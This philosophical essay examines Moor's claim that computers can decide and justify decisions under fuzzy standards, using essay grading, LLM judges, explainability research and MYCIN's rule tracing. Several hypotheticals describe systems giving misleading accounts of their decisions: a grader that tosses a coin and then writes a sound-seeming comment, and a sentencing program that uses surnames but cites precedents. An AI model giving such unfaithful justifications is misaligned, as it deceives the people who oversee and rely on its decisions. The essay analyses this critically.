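# Justifications from Computers That Decide Under Fuzzy Standards

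## Fuzzy standards and Moor's claim about computers

A professor grading an essay has no answer key. The professor weighs the essay's merits against its faults, gives it a B-minus and writes a brief comment. A colleague might have given it a B, and neither could prove the other wrong. Suppose the dean wants to know whether this professor is a competent grader. If the exam were multiple choice, the dean could count the marking mistakes, but essay grading has very few clear mistakes to count. The dean can still read the comments and judge whether the reasons in them are good.

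The philosopher James Moor raised the same problem about computers in *Are There Decisions Computers Should Never Make?* (1979). He held that some computers can decide matters of this kind and give reasons for their decisions, and that these reasons are then an important way to judge the computer's competence. The claim matters more in practice now than it did in 1979, because computer programs score student essays, recommend medical treatment and flag hateful posts, and many can print a paragraph of reasons with each decision. Those reasons may be bad, or they may be good but unrelated to how the program reached its decision, and a reader often cannot tell.

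### Moor's framework

Moor responds to people who deny that computers decide anything by separating two senses of "making a decision". In the narrow sense, it means only selecting a course of action, as when someone picks a card during a card trick. In the broad sense, it also includes finding the options, weighing them and choosing on that basis. A sceptic could grant that computers decide in the narrow sense, much as a tossed coin does, but deny that they ever decide in the broad sense.

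Moor's counterexample is a checkers program by A. L. Samuel. The program looked a few moves ahead and scored each resulting board with a polynomial, in which each term stood for some configuration of pieces and squares. It adjusted the weights of the terms over many games, some against itself, and eventually beat a human champion. A person could choose moves with the same polynomial, only more slowly, and nobody would deny that the person was deciding. Moor also does not think that deciding has to be conscious. People pick their clothes, or steer through heavy traffic while thinking of something else, without noticing that they have decided anything.

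How well a computer decides is then an empirical question, and Moor thought the evidence in 1979 left open whether computers would ever match people at most kinds of decision. He uses "competence" to mean the ability to perform at a given level, so evidence of it has to come largely from performance. He identifies two kinds of such evidence, the decision record (a tally of past decisions scored as correct or incorrect) and the justifications the decider offers.

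How much a decision maker's record and justifications each count depends on the standard. Under a clear standard, an observer can classify every decision, or every series of decisions, as correct or incorrect. Moor's example is betting on a horse race, where the horse either wins or does not. A bettor who regularly picks winners is good at it even if he cannot explain how he does it, and good reasons do little to make up for regular losses. Justifications matter here only when the record is missing or someone has cause to distrust it. The definition includes series of decisions to cover games like checkers. A single move may be hard to call right or wrong, but a series of moves either leads to a win or does not, so Moor counts checkers as a game under clear standards.

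Under a fuzzy standard, at least some of the possible decisions are hard to classify as correct or incorrect. Moor's examples are the choice of a career and the professor's grades. Some decisions under a fuzzy standard can still be clearly wrong. Any colleague would recognise that a professor who fails a brilliant essay has made a mistake, but grading is still fuzzy because many essays might be a B or a B-minus. Moor describes clear and fuzzy standards as two extremes with many cases in between. His definitions do not quite fit that picture, since under them any standard that is not perfectly clear is fuzzy, but the argument requires only that standards can be more or less fuzzy.

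The fuzzier the standard, the harder it is to build up a clear record, and the more important justifications become. Suppose a professor grades a hundred essays, and only ten of the grades are plainly right or plainly wrong. If she got all ten right, she has shown that she can handle the easy essays. For the other ninety, the dean has no score to go by, only the justifications she wrote in the margin. Philosophers disagree about whether such justifications are good evidence.

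Besides performance, Moor considers evidence from inspecting the computer's internal operation, for instance by reading its program. He thinks this is useful in practice but not essential in principle. Good enough performance supports an inductive inference to competence, and people routinely make that inference about each other without looking inside anyone's head. Inspection helps when a decision needs a justification that the computer cannot supply. It also helps programmers during development, since a program that does well in general may still contain hidden bugs. Moor sees little use in asking whether the computer decides on the same basis as a human being. The checkers program looks ahead as a human does, but it also evaluates a polynomial, which a human does not. He cares about whether the computer's basis for deciding reliably produces a reasonable level of performance, including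 justifications where they are relevant.

Moor's claim is that some computers can decide under fuzzy standards and can offer justifications for their decisions. The claim is modest, since it covers only some computers and implies nothing about how good they are. His example was MYCIN, a 1970s program that advised doctors on drugs for bacterial infections and could print the reasoning behind its advice. Even experts disagree about the right therapy in some of these cases, so nobody could compile a complete record of correct and incorrect advice, but a doctor could examine the reasons. Moor was partly answering the computer scientist Joseph Weizenbaum, who thought that courts and psychiatrists should never hand their judgments to a machine. But he was just as critical of people who defend a decision with "the computer says so", a reply he thought should carry no weight until somebody has rigorously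 tested the computer's competence.

### Three sources of fuzziness

Moor does not discuss what makes a standard fuzzy. A standard can be fuzzy because it uses a vague word, because it involves several factors without fixed weights, or because people disagree about its purpose, and a good justification is different in each case.

Vague words have borderline cases. In *Vagueness*, Égré (2026) gives the example of a man 180 centimetres tall, who is neither clearly tall nor clearly not tall. People asked whether an elevator is a vehicle disagree with one another and sometimes with their own earlier answers. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Law and Language* contrasts a speed limit, which nearly every driver clearly keeps or clearly breaks, with a rule against careless driving. Even if driving on bald tyres is careless, it is unclear how worn a tyre must be to count as bald. A grading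 rule that rewards "clear writing" is similarly hard to apply to an essay in which four of the twenty paragraphs are muddled.

Further inquiry can settle some borderline cases. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Vagueness* gives the example of a boy whom nobody can classify as obese or not just by looking at him. His mother can work out his body mass index, and that may settle it. Such a case is borderline only relative to a method of inquiry, whereas no inquiry could settle an absolute borderline case. The difference matters for the decision record. A doctor who has to choose a drug before the laboratory has identified the bacterium may learn next week whether she guessed it correctly, and her guess can then be scored. No later result will show how the muddled essay should have been judged. So part of what looks like a fuzzy standard may be a clear standard applied before the results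 are in.

A standard can also be fuzzy because several factors count and nothing fixes their weights, which Égré calls multidimensionality. The word "intelligent", applied to someone's behaviour, doesn't specify which qualities matter or how to combine them, and measuring each quality exactly wouldn't settle either question. If one essay earns 9 out of 10 for originality and 5 for its use of evidence, and another earns 5 and 8, the first wins by 14 to 13 with equal weights but loses by 21 to 19 if evidence counts double. A professor who prefers the first essay "because it is original" gives a true and relevant reason but doesn't explain why originality should outweigh evidence, which is where a colleague would disagree with her. Choosing a career is fuzzy largely for this reason.

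Other standards have a disputed purpose, as the 1951 English case *Garner v Burr* shows. Parliament had made it an offence to use a vehicle on the road without pneumatic tyres. Lawrence Burr put iron wheels on his chicken coop and pulled it down the road behind his tractor. The magistrates acquitted him, apparently because a chicken coop is not a vehicle. The appeal court reversed the decision because one purpose of the rule was to protect road surfaces, and iron wheels damage a road whatever they carry. The magistrates' own reasons do not survive, but the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy supposes that they gave more weight to the principle that criminal law should punish only what it unequivocally forbids. If that is right, the two courts agreed on the facts, and more facts about the coop would not have settled their disagreement.

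Grades are open to the same dispute. Some teachers think a grade should report the level a student has reached, while others think it should reward progress, so they will grade a weak student's much-improved essay differently. Gallie (1955), in *Essentially Contested Concepts*, argued that some such disputes are genuine even though no argument can resolve them, because "perfectly respectable arguments and evidence" sustain the different sides. Bowker (2026), in *When I say essentially contested concept*, applies the idea to education, and one of the examples is an accreditation body trying to define "competence". This is a slight problem for Moor, whose whole framework is about how to judge competence.

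It also casts doubt on Moor's conclusion that computers may in principle decide a great many things but should never decide our basic goals and values. Johnson (2025), in *Moor's 'Are There Decisions Computers Should Never Make?'*, replies that decisions about values cannot be separated from the rest, because values are intertwined with computer decision making. She seems to be right where people disagree about the purpose of a standard, because a computer that grades the much-improved essay has to favour either level or progress, whether or not anyone intended it to.

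### What a reason can get right or wrong

A justification consists of reasons offered to show that a decision was right, or at least acceptable, under the standard. An explanation describes what caused the decision and need not support it. "The essay ignores the main objection to its thesis" is a justification for a B-minus. "The professor had slept badly and was cross" may explain the B-minus, but nobody would offer it as a justification. Moor uses both words for what MYCIN printed. This did little harm, because the rules that produced MYCIN's advice also supplied the reasons. The reasons in a professor's comment, however, may not be what caused the grade.

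A reason is sound if it is true of the case and supports the decision under the standard. It is operative if it made a difference to the decision. A justification is faithful if it names the operative reasons and leaves none out, and plausible if it convinces its reader. The terms "faithful" and "plausible" come from research on neural networks. In *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) use "plausibility" for how convincing an account of a model's decision is to people, and "faithfulness" for how accurately the account reflects the model's reasoning.

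The professor's comment on the B-minus essay is sound because the essay does ignore the objection, and the rubric the professor has to apply gives credit for dealing with objections. But suppose the professor saw the student's name, remembered a poor essay from last term, settled on B-minus after one page and only then looked for a fault to write down. With another name at the top, the same essay would have got a B. The comment would then be sound but not faithful, because the grade depended on the name rather than the missing objection. *Benchmarking Faithfulness* (2023) makes the corresponding point about neural networks, that an account can be plausible and objectively correct but still misdescribe a model that reached the same conclusion by another route.

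A second essay gets a C-plus and the comment "Six pages is too short". The comment is faithful, because length was the professor's only reason for the grade. But it is unsound, because the rubric has no rule about length and the essay covers everything it should in six pages. If she had instead overlooked the endnotes, marked the essay down for lacking sources, and written "No sources", her comment would be just as unsound, but the mistake would be about the facts rather than the standard.

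The bad comment may be more useful to the dean because it shows what is wrong with the grading, and the dean can tell the professor to stop counting pages. The comment about the objection justifies one B-minus well, but it is a poor guide to how the professor will grade the next student whose name she remembers.

Either comment could be plausible. *Aligning Faithful Interpretations with their Social Attribution* (2020) treats an account as plausible if it can convince people, even if the decision was wrong or the account is unfaithful. A reader's approval therefore cannot establish faithfulness. Jacovi and Goldberg argue that if people understood the model well enough to judge whether an account of it is faithful, they would not need the account. They think the worst case may be an account that is plausible but unfaithful, and they imagine a judge relying on such an account of a program's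 prediction that a defendant will reoffend.

They also argue that faithfulness comes in degrees. Any account of a decision is an approximation. A professor's two-line comment, for example, could hardly list everything that influenced the decision. Perfect faithfulness is therefore probably impossible, and it makes more sense to ask whether an account is faithful enough for its use. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) also treats faithfulness as a matter of degree and insists that a check on an explanation must be one that the explanation could fail.

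The computers at issue today are mostly language models. A language model is a neural network trained on text, and it writes its answers one word or piece of a word at a time. If a user asks for reasons, it produces them the same way. Some models write step-by-step text before they answer, called a chain of thought, which can influence the answer. Reasons written after the answer cannot influence it, though they may still correctly describe what did. An LLM judge is a large language model instructed to score or compare pieces of work against a rubric. When the work is a student essay, the LLM judge is in the professor's position, and the dean's question applies to its comments too.

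The computer's justifications may also be easier to believe than the professor's. Jacovi and Goldberg describe systems in which a separate component learns to write explanations from examples of explanatory text. They note that this training favours plausibility and does not guarantee faithfulness. *Faithfulness vs. Plausibility* (2024) similarly criticises research on the explanations large language models give of their own answers, because most evaluations look at whether the explanations are plausible. As an example of the danger, the paper describes a doctor who accepts such an explanation without checking it and gives a patient the wrong treatment.

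## Arguments about what makes an offered reason a justification

Suppose the college replaces the professor with an LLM judge, which gives the same essay a B-minus and the same comment, "The essay ignores the main objection to its thesis." The comment is as true as when the professor wrote it, and the rubric still gives credit for dealing with objections. Whether the student now has a justification for the grade depends on what a justification is, and there are two different views of that.

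### Reasons as content and reasons as commitments

On the content view, a justification is a set of reasons, and its quality doesn't depend on who produces it. A valid proof is still valid when a student copies it without understanding it. On the commitment view, justifying is an act, and only someone who can be held to the reasons they give can do it. For example, if a professor marks down one essay for ignoring an objection but gives an A to another with the same fault, her students can complain, and she has to change a grade or explain the difference.

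Philosophers also distinguish normative reasons, which favour an act, from motivating reasons, for which someone did it. The missing objection is a normative reason for a B-minus even if the professor never noticed it, but it is her motivating reason only if she gave the B-minus because of it. A sound reason is a normative reason under a particular standard. An operative reason need not be a motivating one, since the student's name can lower a grade without the professor ever treating it as a reason. Zerilli, Knott and colleagues (2018) draw much the same distinction between reasons and causes in *Transparency in Algorithmic and Human Decision-Making*. If Mary stays at home on a Saturday night to save for a house, her friends ask for her reasons rather than the causes of her behaviour, because an unconscious motive does not belong to her as her reasons do.

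On the content view, the LLM judge's comment can justify the grade just as the professor's did. The dean checks whether the comment is true and whether it supports a B-minus, and need not decide whether a machine has motives. On the commitment view, the comment is only a draft until somebody adopts it, such as a lecturer who signs the grade and will answer the student's questions.

In *Moral Responsibility and Decision-making Computers*, Alrawashdeh (2023) gives a reason to think that no machine could do more than draft a justification. Holding someone responsible involves attitudes such as resentment and gratitude, which make sense only towards beings that grasp moral reasons. She thinks a computer could not grasp such reasons without consciousness, pleasure and pain. She would still let computers make "derivative decisions", which apply someone else's standard, as a referee applies the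 rules of a sport. A person must then be willing to take responsibility for the result.

Moor combines the two views. He treats justifications as evidence of competence, which requires only the content view, but he also says that computers are not legally or morally responsible for their decisions, since "one cannot sue a computer". These claims are consistent, because the dean can learn something about the LLM judge from its comments without supposing that it takes responsibility for them.

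*What machines shouldn't do* argues that people judge an evaluation by the considerations used to reach it, that contemporary AI cannot provide these considerations, and that nobody can therefore judge its evaluations. If that were right, Moor's claim would fail for today's systems. But the dean can judge the B-minus without knowing what produced it, because the dean can see that the comment about the missing objection is true and relevant. This may not be enough to judge the grader.

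Neither view judges a justification by how persuasive it is. Indurkhya, in *Is morality the last frontier for machines?*, argues that machines facing hard moral choices should give justifications that people find psychologically compelling. He points out that people accept strict triage rules from nurses and doctors but resist similar procedures from a machine. Compelling justifications may help machines win acceptance, but they can still rest on a false claim about the patient. On the content view, such a justification is bad, and on the commitment view, somebody has to answer for it.

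### Weizenbaum's objection and Moor's reply

Joseph Weizenbaum objected to computer judges and psychiatrists even if their decisions were correct. In the passages Moor quotes, he grants that computers can make judicial decisions, if only by flipping coins in very sophisticated ways, and that some may even be correct. But they would be correct "always and necessarily on bases no human being should be willing to accept". He thought that any intelligence a computer has is alien to human concerns, and he compared computers to people from another culture who judge their hosts' affairs on grounds that do not fit the situation.

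Moor answers that this confuses lack of information with lack of competence. A physician from outside a community may make better medical decisions than anyone in it, and a computer may be very good at deciding how to treat bacterial infections even though it never has one. He adds that Weizenbaum never clarifies what he means by "bases". The word could refer to the computer's internal operation or to the justifications it could give, and Weizenbaum has not shown that either must be unacceptable. A computer might conceivably support its legal decisions with detailed precedents or a superb theory of justice, and its psychiatric decisions with instructive clinical observations. Moor concedes that this may never happen, but argues that nothing rules it out.

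This is enough to refute "always and necessarily". Weizenbaum needed to show that no computer could ever decide on acceptable grounds. An analogy with foreigners cannot show that, because foreigners can learn.

The reply is weaker when a computer's stated reasons differ from the internal basis for its decision. Moor considers the two separately and accepts any internal basis that performs reliably. Under a fuzzy standard, though, people can assess performance mostly by the justifications. A sentencing program could base a sentence on the defendant's surname and then print excellent precedents for it. The program would pass Moor's test, but Weizenbaum would still be right that it decided on a basis nobody should accept. So Moor must also assume that good stated reasons usually come from an acceptable internal basis. That assumption is reasonable for MYCIN, whose advice and reasons came from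 the same rules, but it does not hold for computers in general.

Weizenbaum may also have meant that a judge's right to sentence people does not come from knowledge at all, in which case superb precedents would be irrelevant. That view would better explain why he called it a "monstrous obscenity" even to ask what a judge knows that we cannot tell a computer, which would be a strange reaction to a worry about poor reasoning. Moor allows for this view, since he accepts that there may be good reasons to deny outsiders the power to make certain decisions, however competent they are.

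### Justifications that take their goals as given

Johnson argues that Moor cannot reserve basic values for human beings, because values are already part of computer decisions. If Johnson is right, a computer's justification may depend on an unstated choice of values.

In one of Moor's own examples, a company spokesman announces that a computer has decided on a 20% layoff, when the computer has only worked out which 20% of the employees have the least seniority. Moor uses the case to warn against exaggerating what a computer has done. The computer could also print a true reason beside each name, "fewer years of service than anyone who stays". That reason is sound if the standard is seniority, but it does not address whether the company should dismiss anyone, or why it should go by seniority rather than the quality of people's work.

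Such a justification shows that the decision is right only on the condition that the goal is right, and a reader who overlooks the condition will think it shows more. *Towards a Framework Combining Machine Ethics and Machine Explainability* (Baum, Hermanns and Speith, 2019) describes a hospital robot for which this difference could be fatal to a patient. The robot looks after three patients and has a limited battery. At each point it can answer a request or recharge, and it picks the option with the highest expected utility, the average value of the possible outcomes weighted by their probabilities. Now a patient needs resuscitating, but if the robot helps, it will not have enough power to get back to the charger, and more emergencies are likely later.

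Suppose, with invented numbers, that helping now saves one life for certain, and that recharging first gives an 80% chance of saving two lives later. Recharging saves 1.6 lives on average, so the robot leaves to recharge. The reason "This saves more lives on average" is true, and it supports leaving if the goal is to save as many lives as possible. Baum and colleagues think at least some ethicists would say that the robot should save the patient in front of it, and that people would not trust a robot that left. These ethicists can accept the arithmetic, but they reject the goal of saving as many lives as possible.

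Baum and colleagues propose to restrict the robot with explicit moral principles, which people choose and rank in advance. This is close to what Moor wanted, and it also lets the robot name the principle it relies on when it justifies a decision. It is harder to do for an LLM judge whose rubric rewards originality and use of evidence but gives no weights. No person chose which of the two its grades favour, and the comment "original, but thin on evidence" does not reveal which it is. Johnson's criticism applies most directly here. Moor might answer that originality in essays is hardly a basic value. That would defend his rule in the case of grading, but not in the case of the hospital robot, where the priority is between one person's life and the lives of others.

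A better comment would add that the rubric did not specify a weighting and that the grade counted evidence double. The student could then object to the weighting, and the dean could overrule it. Stating the goal does not justify it, and at some point there are no further reasons to give. Moor points out that, by definition, there are no further goals by which to evaluate basic goals. Human justifications end at the same point, so this is not a defect specific to machines. The professor also takes the purpose of grading for granted, but her students can ask her about it.

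### The double-standard dispute

Much of the argument over machine reasons is about how they compare with the reasons people give. Zerilli and colleagues think critics of AI demand more from machines than anyone demands from people. Someone who has spent months deciding whether to marry or which house to buy will usually explain the choice in a few sentences, naming the factor that seemed to matter most. Officials explain their decisions in the same way. A loan officer may be reacting to an applicant's clothes in the first few seconds of the interview, but the officer's letter will mention income and debts. Experiments confirm that people often get their own motives wrong and invent reasons afterwards, yet nobody asks the loan officer to describe the brain processes involved.

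Zerilli and colleagues find the double standard in a 2018 report by a House of Lords committee. The committee said that an AI system with a substantial effect on someone's life should not be used unless it can generate a "full and satisfactory explanation" of its decisions. This requirement might delay the use of neural networks for years in the fields where they could do the most good.

Zerilli and colleagues base their alternative on the work of the philosopher Daniel Dennett, who distinguished three ways of explaining what a thing does: by its physical make-up, its design, or its beliefs and desires. He called the third the intentional stance. Mary's wish to save for a house explains why she spent the evening at home better than any account of her neurons would. Zerilli and colleagues want explanations of machine decisions to work at a similar level. A program that predicts car accidents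 might report that the driver's age, inexperience and frequent night trips counted most. Such reasons are selective, and they usually explain why one thing happened instead of another. An insurance applicant can use them, unlike a list of several million connection weights.

This is a sensible account of what form a justification should take, but it does less to show that the justification is faithful. Zerilli and colleagues acknowledge that an explanation can be useful without being true, and they base their case partly on how often human explanations are untrue. But if the loan officer's letter is a poor guide to how the officer decides, we could remove the double standard just as well by trusting such letters less.

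One team of psychologists defended equal treatment on different grounds. According to The Psychologist, they concluded that holding algorithms to stricter transparency standards than people may harm society when the algorithms are more accurate and we only imagine that we understand the people. This argument depends on the algorithms being more accurate. A bank can eventually check loan decisions by counting defaults, but most essay grades have no such check, so nobody can excuse an opaque grader by pointing to its results.

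Günther and Kasirzadeh (2021), in *Algorithmic and human decision making*, reply to Zerilli and colleagues with the crash of Lion Air Flight 610, which killed 189 people. An automatic system on the Boeing 737 Max relied heavily on a single sensor, and when that sensor failed, the system pushed the aircraft's nose down. From the intentional stance, the system "believed" the nose was too high and acted sensibly on that belief. This explanation leaves out the sensor, which an investigator needs to know about. Human behavior may also call for a design explanation, as when a neurological disorder makes someone shout obscenities, but a machine's design is far easier to examine and change than a brain. Günther and Kasirzadeh conclude that we are more responsible for how machines decide and should ask more of them by default.

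The Boeing case shows that explanations of this kind are sometimes indispensable, but it concerns a failure under a clear standard. Everyone agreed that the aircraft should not have dived, and nobody was looking for reasons in favour of the dive. Their other argument has more bearing on fuzzy standards. They imagine a neural network that recognises dogs in pictures. One deciding feature might be the seventh power of one pixel's value, divided by the cube of another's and multiplied by a third value and the cube root of a fourth, which corresponds to no belief about dogs. The network may be accurate, but it has no reasons that anyone could state in ordinary words, and a simpler model that approximates it may misdescribe what it does. If an LLM judge's grades depended on features like this one, nobody could check whether its fluent comments about objections and evidence described how it had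 reached those grades.

Even when a professor and a program both give inaccurate accounts of their decisions, Peters (2022), in *Explainable AI lacks regulative reasons*, argues that they differ because people can come to act on the reasons they give. Imagine a recruiter who rejects an applicant and says it was for lack of experience. Even if that was not the real cause, she is now under pressure to act accordingly, because her colleagues will accuse her of inconsistency if she hires someone equally inexperienced the following week. Her stated reason can therefore influence her later decisions. Peters compares this with a program that predicts reoffending and a second program that explains the predictions. The explanation cites the prisoner's age when the prediction depends on ethnicity. Because the second program has no influence on the first, the explanation stays wrong until a programmer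 notices.

This argument adds a practical benefit to the commitment view. A person's reasons are useful partly because she will try to live up to them, which makes her later decisions easier to predict. Peters does not claim that human explanations are always more accurate than a computer's, and he knew of no study that had compared the two directly. He also describes systems in which one program decides and another explains. A language model can do both, and its stated reason may influence its next answers while that reason remains in the text the model is working from. But if someone uses the model to grade thirty essays in separate sessions, it starts each one without its earlier reasons unless someone supplies them. Consistency also doesn't make a reason sound. The professor who has written "Six pages is too short" may feel obliged to mark down every other six-page essay, even if length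 is a bad reason to do so.

Hill, in *Against the Double Standard Argument in AI Ethics*, is willing to grant that machines are as transparent as people, but argues that their hidden processes differ. Human beings share a long evolutionary history, so their hidden processes are fairly stable and similar. AI systems learn quickly, from different data and for different purposes, and their hidden processes may be dangerous in ways that people's are not. Human racism, for example, takes familiar forms, while an AI system may discriminate in new ways and hide this behind a plausible reason. Hill offers no measurements of how uniform people are, and he is generous in treating human opacity as safe. Still, his argument explains why identical comments from a professor and an LLM judge can deserve different degrees of trust, since a dean who has known many professors can guess what usually lies behind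 a professor's comment.

Public authorities have a simpler reason to prefer explanations in ordinary language. A contribution to Verfassungsblog recommends keeping the existing human standard when agencies use AI, because the agency then remains fully responsible and people can question it about the decision. The contribution agrees with Zerilli and colleagues about the form of the explanation, but it also makes a human institution answerable for what the explanation says.

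### What decision-makers owe to the people they decide about

A judge who grants or refuses bail by tossing a coin wrongs the defendant, even if she tells everyone about the coin. Grant, Behrends and Basl (2023), in *What we owe to decision-subjects*, use this case to show that disclosing how one decided is not enough. They say the judge owed the defendant "due consideration", a way of deciding that responds to the defendant's moral claims. They argue that relying on a "black box", a complex system whose rules its users do not know, often makes due consideration harder to give.

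Due consideration includes finding the facts. Suppose a program rates a defendant as dangerous because of his long criminal record, but a neurologist testifies that a brain tumour caused the crimes and that surgeons have removed it. The program cannot take this testimony into account. A judge who follows the rating anyway treats the defendant unfairly, however accurate the program is on average. Due consideration also requires a decision-maker to set some evidence aside. Amazon abandoned a recruitment program after discovering that it marked down applicants whose CVs contained the word "women's". Such a program could print a true remark about each rejected woman's lack of experience, and the remark might even support the rejection, but it would not make the process fair. Similarly, the comment from the professor who was influenced by the student's name shows that the essay deserved a B-minus,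 but not that she read it fairly.

Decision-makers also have to weigh claims that are not predictions. An employer who has promised a new post to an employee must give that promise some weight, but a program that ranks candidates by expected performance will leave it out. Grant and colleagues think designers can rarely foresee all such claims, and that with a black box nobody can read the rules to see which claims it covers.

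A machine could in principle satisfy all of these requirements, since they concern only the rules used to decide. Grant and colleagues add a duty that no machine can satisfy, which they call agential consideration. They imagine that scientists can build a perfect model of any juror. Lawyers question the jurors as usual, and then the jurors go home while their models hear the case. Each model considers the evidence its juror would have heard, applies the same rules and reaches the verdict the juror would have reached. Grant and colleagues still find this objectionable, even if the defendant could read everything about the models' deliberations. They argue that jurors who convict someone take responsibility for the punishment on behalf of the community and show respect for the defendant as a fellow citizen, and that nobody does this when the models decide.

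A supporter of the content view might not share the intuition, since it is not obvious what the defendant has lost if the reasons and the verdicts are identical. It would be odd to say that the defendant has lost a justification, because human jurors in this example give only a verdict. The commitment itself must be what is missing. This may be the best version of Weizenbaum's point, and it does not contradict Moor's claim about competence, since the models are stipulated to be exactly as competent as the jurors. Grant and colleagues also allow that other advantages could outweigh the duty. Their examples include financial advisers and people making medical decisions for an unconscious partner. It is less clear whether a student has the same claim on a teacher. If so, the teacher could satisfy it by reading the essay and agreeing with the LLM judge's comment, but not by signing the comment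 unread.

Grant and colleagues answer the double-standard charge partly by accepting it. Humans also rely on improper evidence without knowing it, so there are reasons to avoid human deciders too. A third option is a simple statistical model whose rules anyone can inspect, and such models often predict about as well as black boxes. This is a good answer for bail and loans, where a short list of factors may be enough, but it helps little with essays, because a formula that counted words and footnotes could be fully open to inspection and still not measure whether an argument works.

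### From good reasons to competence

Moor's use of justifications as evidence can survive all this, but how strong the evidence is remains to be settled. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in the light of evidence, makes the question precise. Let C mean that a system is competent and G that it has given good reasons for a decision. Then:

P(C | G) = P(G | C) × P(C) / [P(G | C) × P(C) + P(G | not C) × P(not C)]

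Suppose, using invented numbers, that half of the available systems are competent, so the dean starts with a probability of 0.5 that a given system is competent. Suppose also that a competent system gives good reasons for a particular grade 90% of the time. Out of 100 systems, 50 are competent, and 45 of those give good reasons. If incompetent systems give good reasons only 20% of the time, another 10 systems do so, and for a dean who sees good reasons, the probability of competence rises to 45 out of 55, or 0.82. But if incompetent systems give good reasons 80% of the time, another 40 do so, and the probability rises only to 45 out of 85, or 0.53, so the dean has learned almost nothing about whether the system is competent.

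In the second case, bad reasons are more informative than good ones. Five competent systems and ten incompetent ones will give bad reasons, so a bad reason lowers the probability of competence from 0.5 to 0.33, while a good reason raises it only to 0.53.

Reading more comments helps less than one might expect, because the comments are unlikely to be independent evidence. If they were, ten good ones in a row would raise the probability from 0.53 to 0.76. But a system that can write a good comment for a badly chosen grade can probably do it again for the next essay, so by the tenth comment the dean is mostly confirming that the system writes well.

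The calculation also assumes that the dean can recognise good reasons. If the dean can only tell whether a comment is plausible, the calculation should instead use the rate at which an incompetent system produces plausible comments. That rate will be higher if the system writes fluently.

Fuzzy standards make the problem worse. If an essay could reasonably get either a B or a B-minus, there are probably true and relevant things to say in favour of each. A system could toss a coin between the two grades and then write a comment that dwells on the essay's merits if the coin gave a B and on its faults otherwise. Every comment could be sound, even though the system can only recognise merits and faults and cannot weigh them against each other, which is the hard part of grading. Moor wanted justifications to make up for what the decision record could not show in such cases, but these are also the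 cases in which it is easiest to find good reasons for whatever decision one has already made.

A professor could do the same, but the dean has some idea how rare that is. People who can write a perceptive comment on an essay have usually learned to do so by reading and judging many essays. A machine may have learned to write such comments without learning to judge essays. So how much evidence of competence a good justification provides depends on how easily a system can produce one without being competent to decide. This may differ between a program like MYCIN and a language model, or between two language models.

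The dean can make it harder by asking for comments that explain why each essay got, say, a B-minus instead of a B. The coin-tossing system then has to claim, for one essay after another, that the faults outweigh the merits. Over many essays, it will probably treat thin evidence as decisive in one case and trivial in another just like it.

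## Rule-based systems that print their reasons

MYCIN could print only the rules it had used, so a doctor who read them saw the program's actual grounds for its answer. It could not pick an answer first and then find something good to write about it, as the coin-tossing grader did. The rules could still be wrong, and even a correct rule might contain no clue to why it was correct.

### How MYCIN reached its advice

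Edward Shortliffe and others built MYCIN at Stanford University to help doctors choose an antibiotic, often before the laboratory had identified the bacterium. The doctor answered questions at a terminal, and the program applied if-then rules that its builders had obtained from infectious disease specialists. Shortliffe's *Details of the Consultation System* describes an original set of 200 rules, and by 1978 there were almost 500.

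Rule 009 is one of the shortest. If the organism is gram-negative (the result of a standard staining test) and a coccus (round), there is "strongly suggestive evidence (.8)" that it is *Neisseria*, a genus that includes a common cause of meningitis.

MYCIN applied such rules by backward chaining, working from a goal back to the facts it required. If the goal was to identify an organism, the program collected every rule that drew a conclusion about the organism's identity and tried them one by one. It needed the result of the stain to try Rule 009, so finding that result became a new goal. The program then either asked the doctor for the result or looked for other rules that could infer it, and those rules could set further goals. The program therefore asked a question only when a rule needed the answer.

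The .8 in Rule 009 is a certainty factor, a number from −1 to +1 that is positive for evidence supporting a conclusion and negative for evidence against it. Scott, Clancey and colleagues define it in *Methods for Generating Explanations* as the strength of belief the conclusion would deserve if the rule's conditions were definitely true. When the conditions were uncertain, MYCIN multiplied the rule's factor by the certainty of the least certain condition. If the doctor was sure of the stain but gave the round shape a certainty of only .5, Rule 009 supported *Neisseria* to the degree .5 × .8 = .4.

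Several rules could support the same conclusion. MYCIN combined two positive factors with this formula:

CF = CF1 + CF2(1 − CF1)

When two rules support the same conclusion, the second closes part of the gap between the first rule's factor and 1. One MYCIN rule gives .4 for *E. coli* as the cause of a bacterial meningitis if the patient takes corticosteroids, and another gives .75 if the patient's white blood cell count is very low. If both rules apply, the result is .4 + .75 × .6 = .85. Applying them in the other order gives .75 + .4 × .25, which is also .85.

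The formula treats the two rules as separate pieces of evidence, but they may not be. Steroids weaken the immune system, and a low white cell count is a sign of that weakness, so MYCIN may be counting one fact twice. The factors are also not ordinary probabilities. The white-cell rule gives .5 to each of two other bacteria, so its three factors add up to 1.75, while the probabilities of rival causes can't total more than 1.

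In *Extensions to Rules for Explanation and Tutoring*, first published in 1983, Clancey found that the certainty factor in many of the rules combines the strength of the evidence with a judgment of costs and benefits. The factor also reflects how important it is to consider a disease when choosing treatment, so .4 could mean that the disease is fairly likely, or that it is unlikely but too dangerous to leave untreated. A doctor who reads "strongly suggestive evidence" will take it as a statement about the evidence, when part of it may be a judgment about which risks to accept. This is the kind of hidden value judgment that Johnson had in mind.

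### A WHY and HOW exchange

A doctor could type WHY instead of answering any of MYCIN's questions. In a transcript that Scott and colleagues published, the fifteenth question is whether the patient caught the infection in hospital. When the user types WHY, MYCIN prints that the answer will help to determine the organism's category, and that it has already established that the organism is gram-negative, rod-shaped and facultative (able to live with or without oxygen). If the patient did not catch the infection in hospital, the reply continues, there is strongly suggestive evidence (.8) that the organism belongs to the Enterobacteriaceae, the family that includes *E. coli*. The reply ends with the rule's number, 037.

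The user types WHY again to learn why the category matters. MYCIN prints that the category is needed to identify the organism, along with Rule 003, which connects the two. The user then types HOW to ask about facts that MYCIN has presented as established. For the organism's use of oxygen, the program cites Rule 027, which gave .8 for facultative and .2 for anaerobic. For the stain, it prints "You said so" and the number of the question where the user had entered the result.

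The program finds these answers in a history tree, a record it builds during the consultation. The goal of identifying the organism is at the top of this part of the tree. The goal of finding the category, which Rule 003 required, is below it, and the goal of learning where the patient caught the infection, which Rule 037 required, is below that. WHY moves one step up the tree and HOW moves down. The tree also records the rules that failed, so after the consultation a doctor can ask why MYCIN did not reach some other conclusion.

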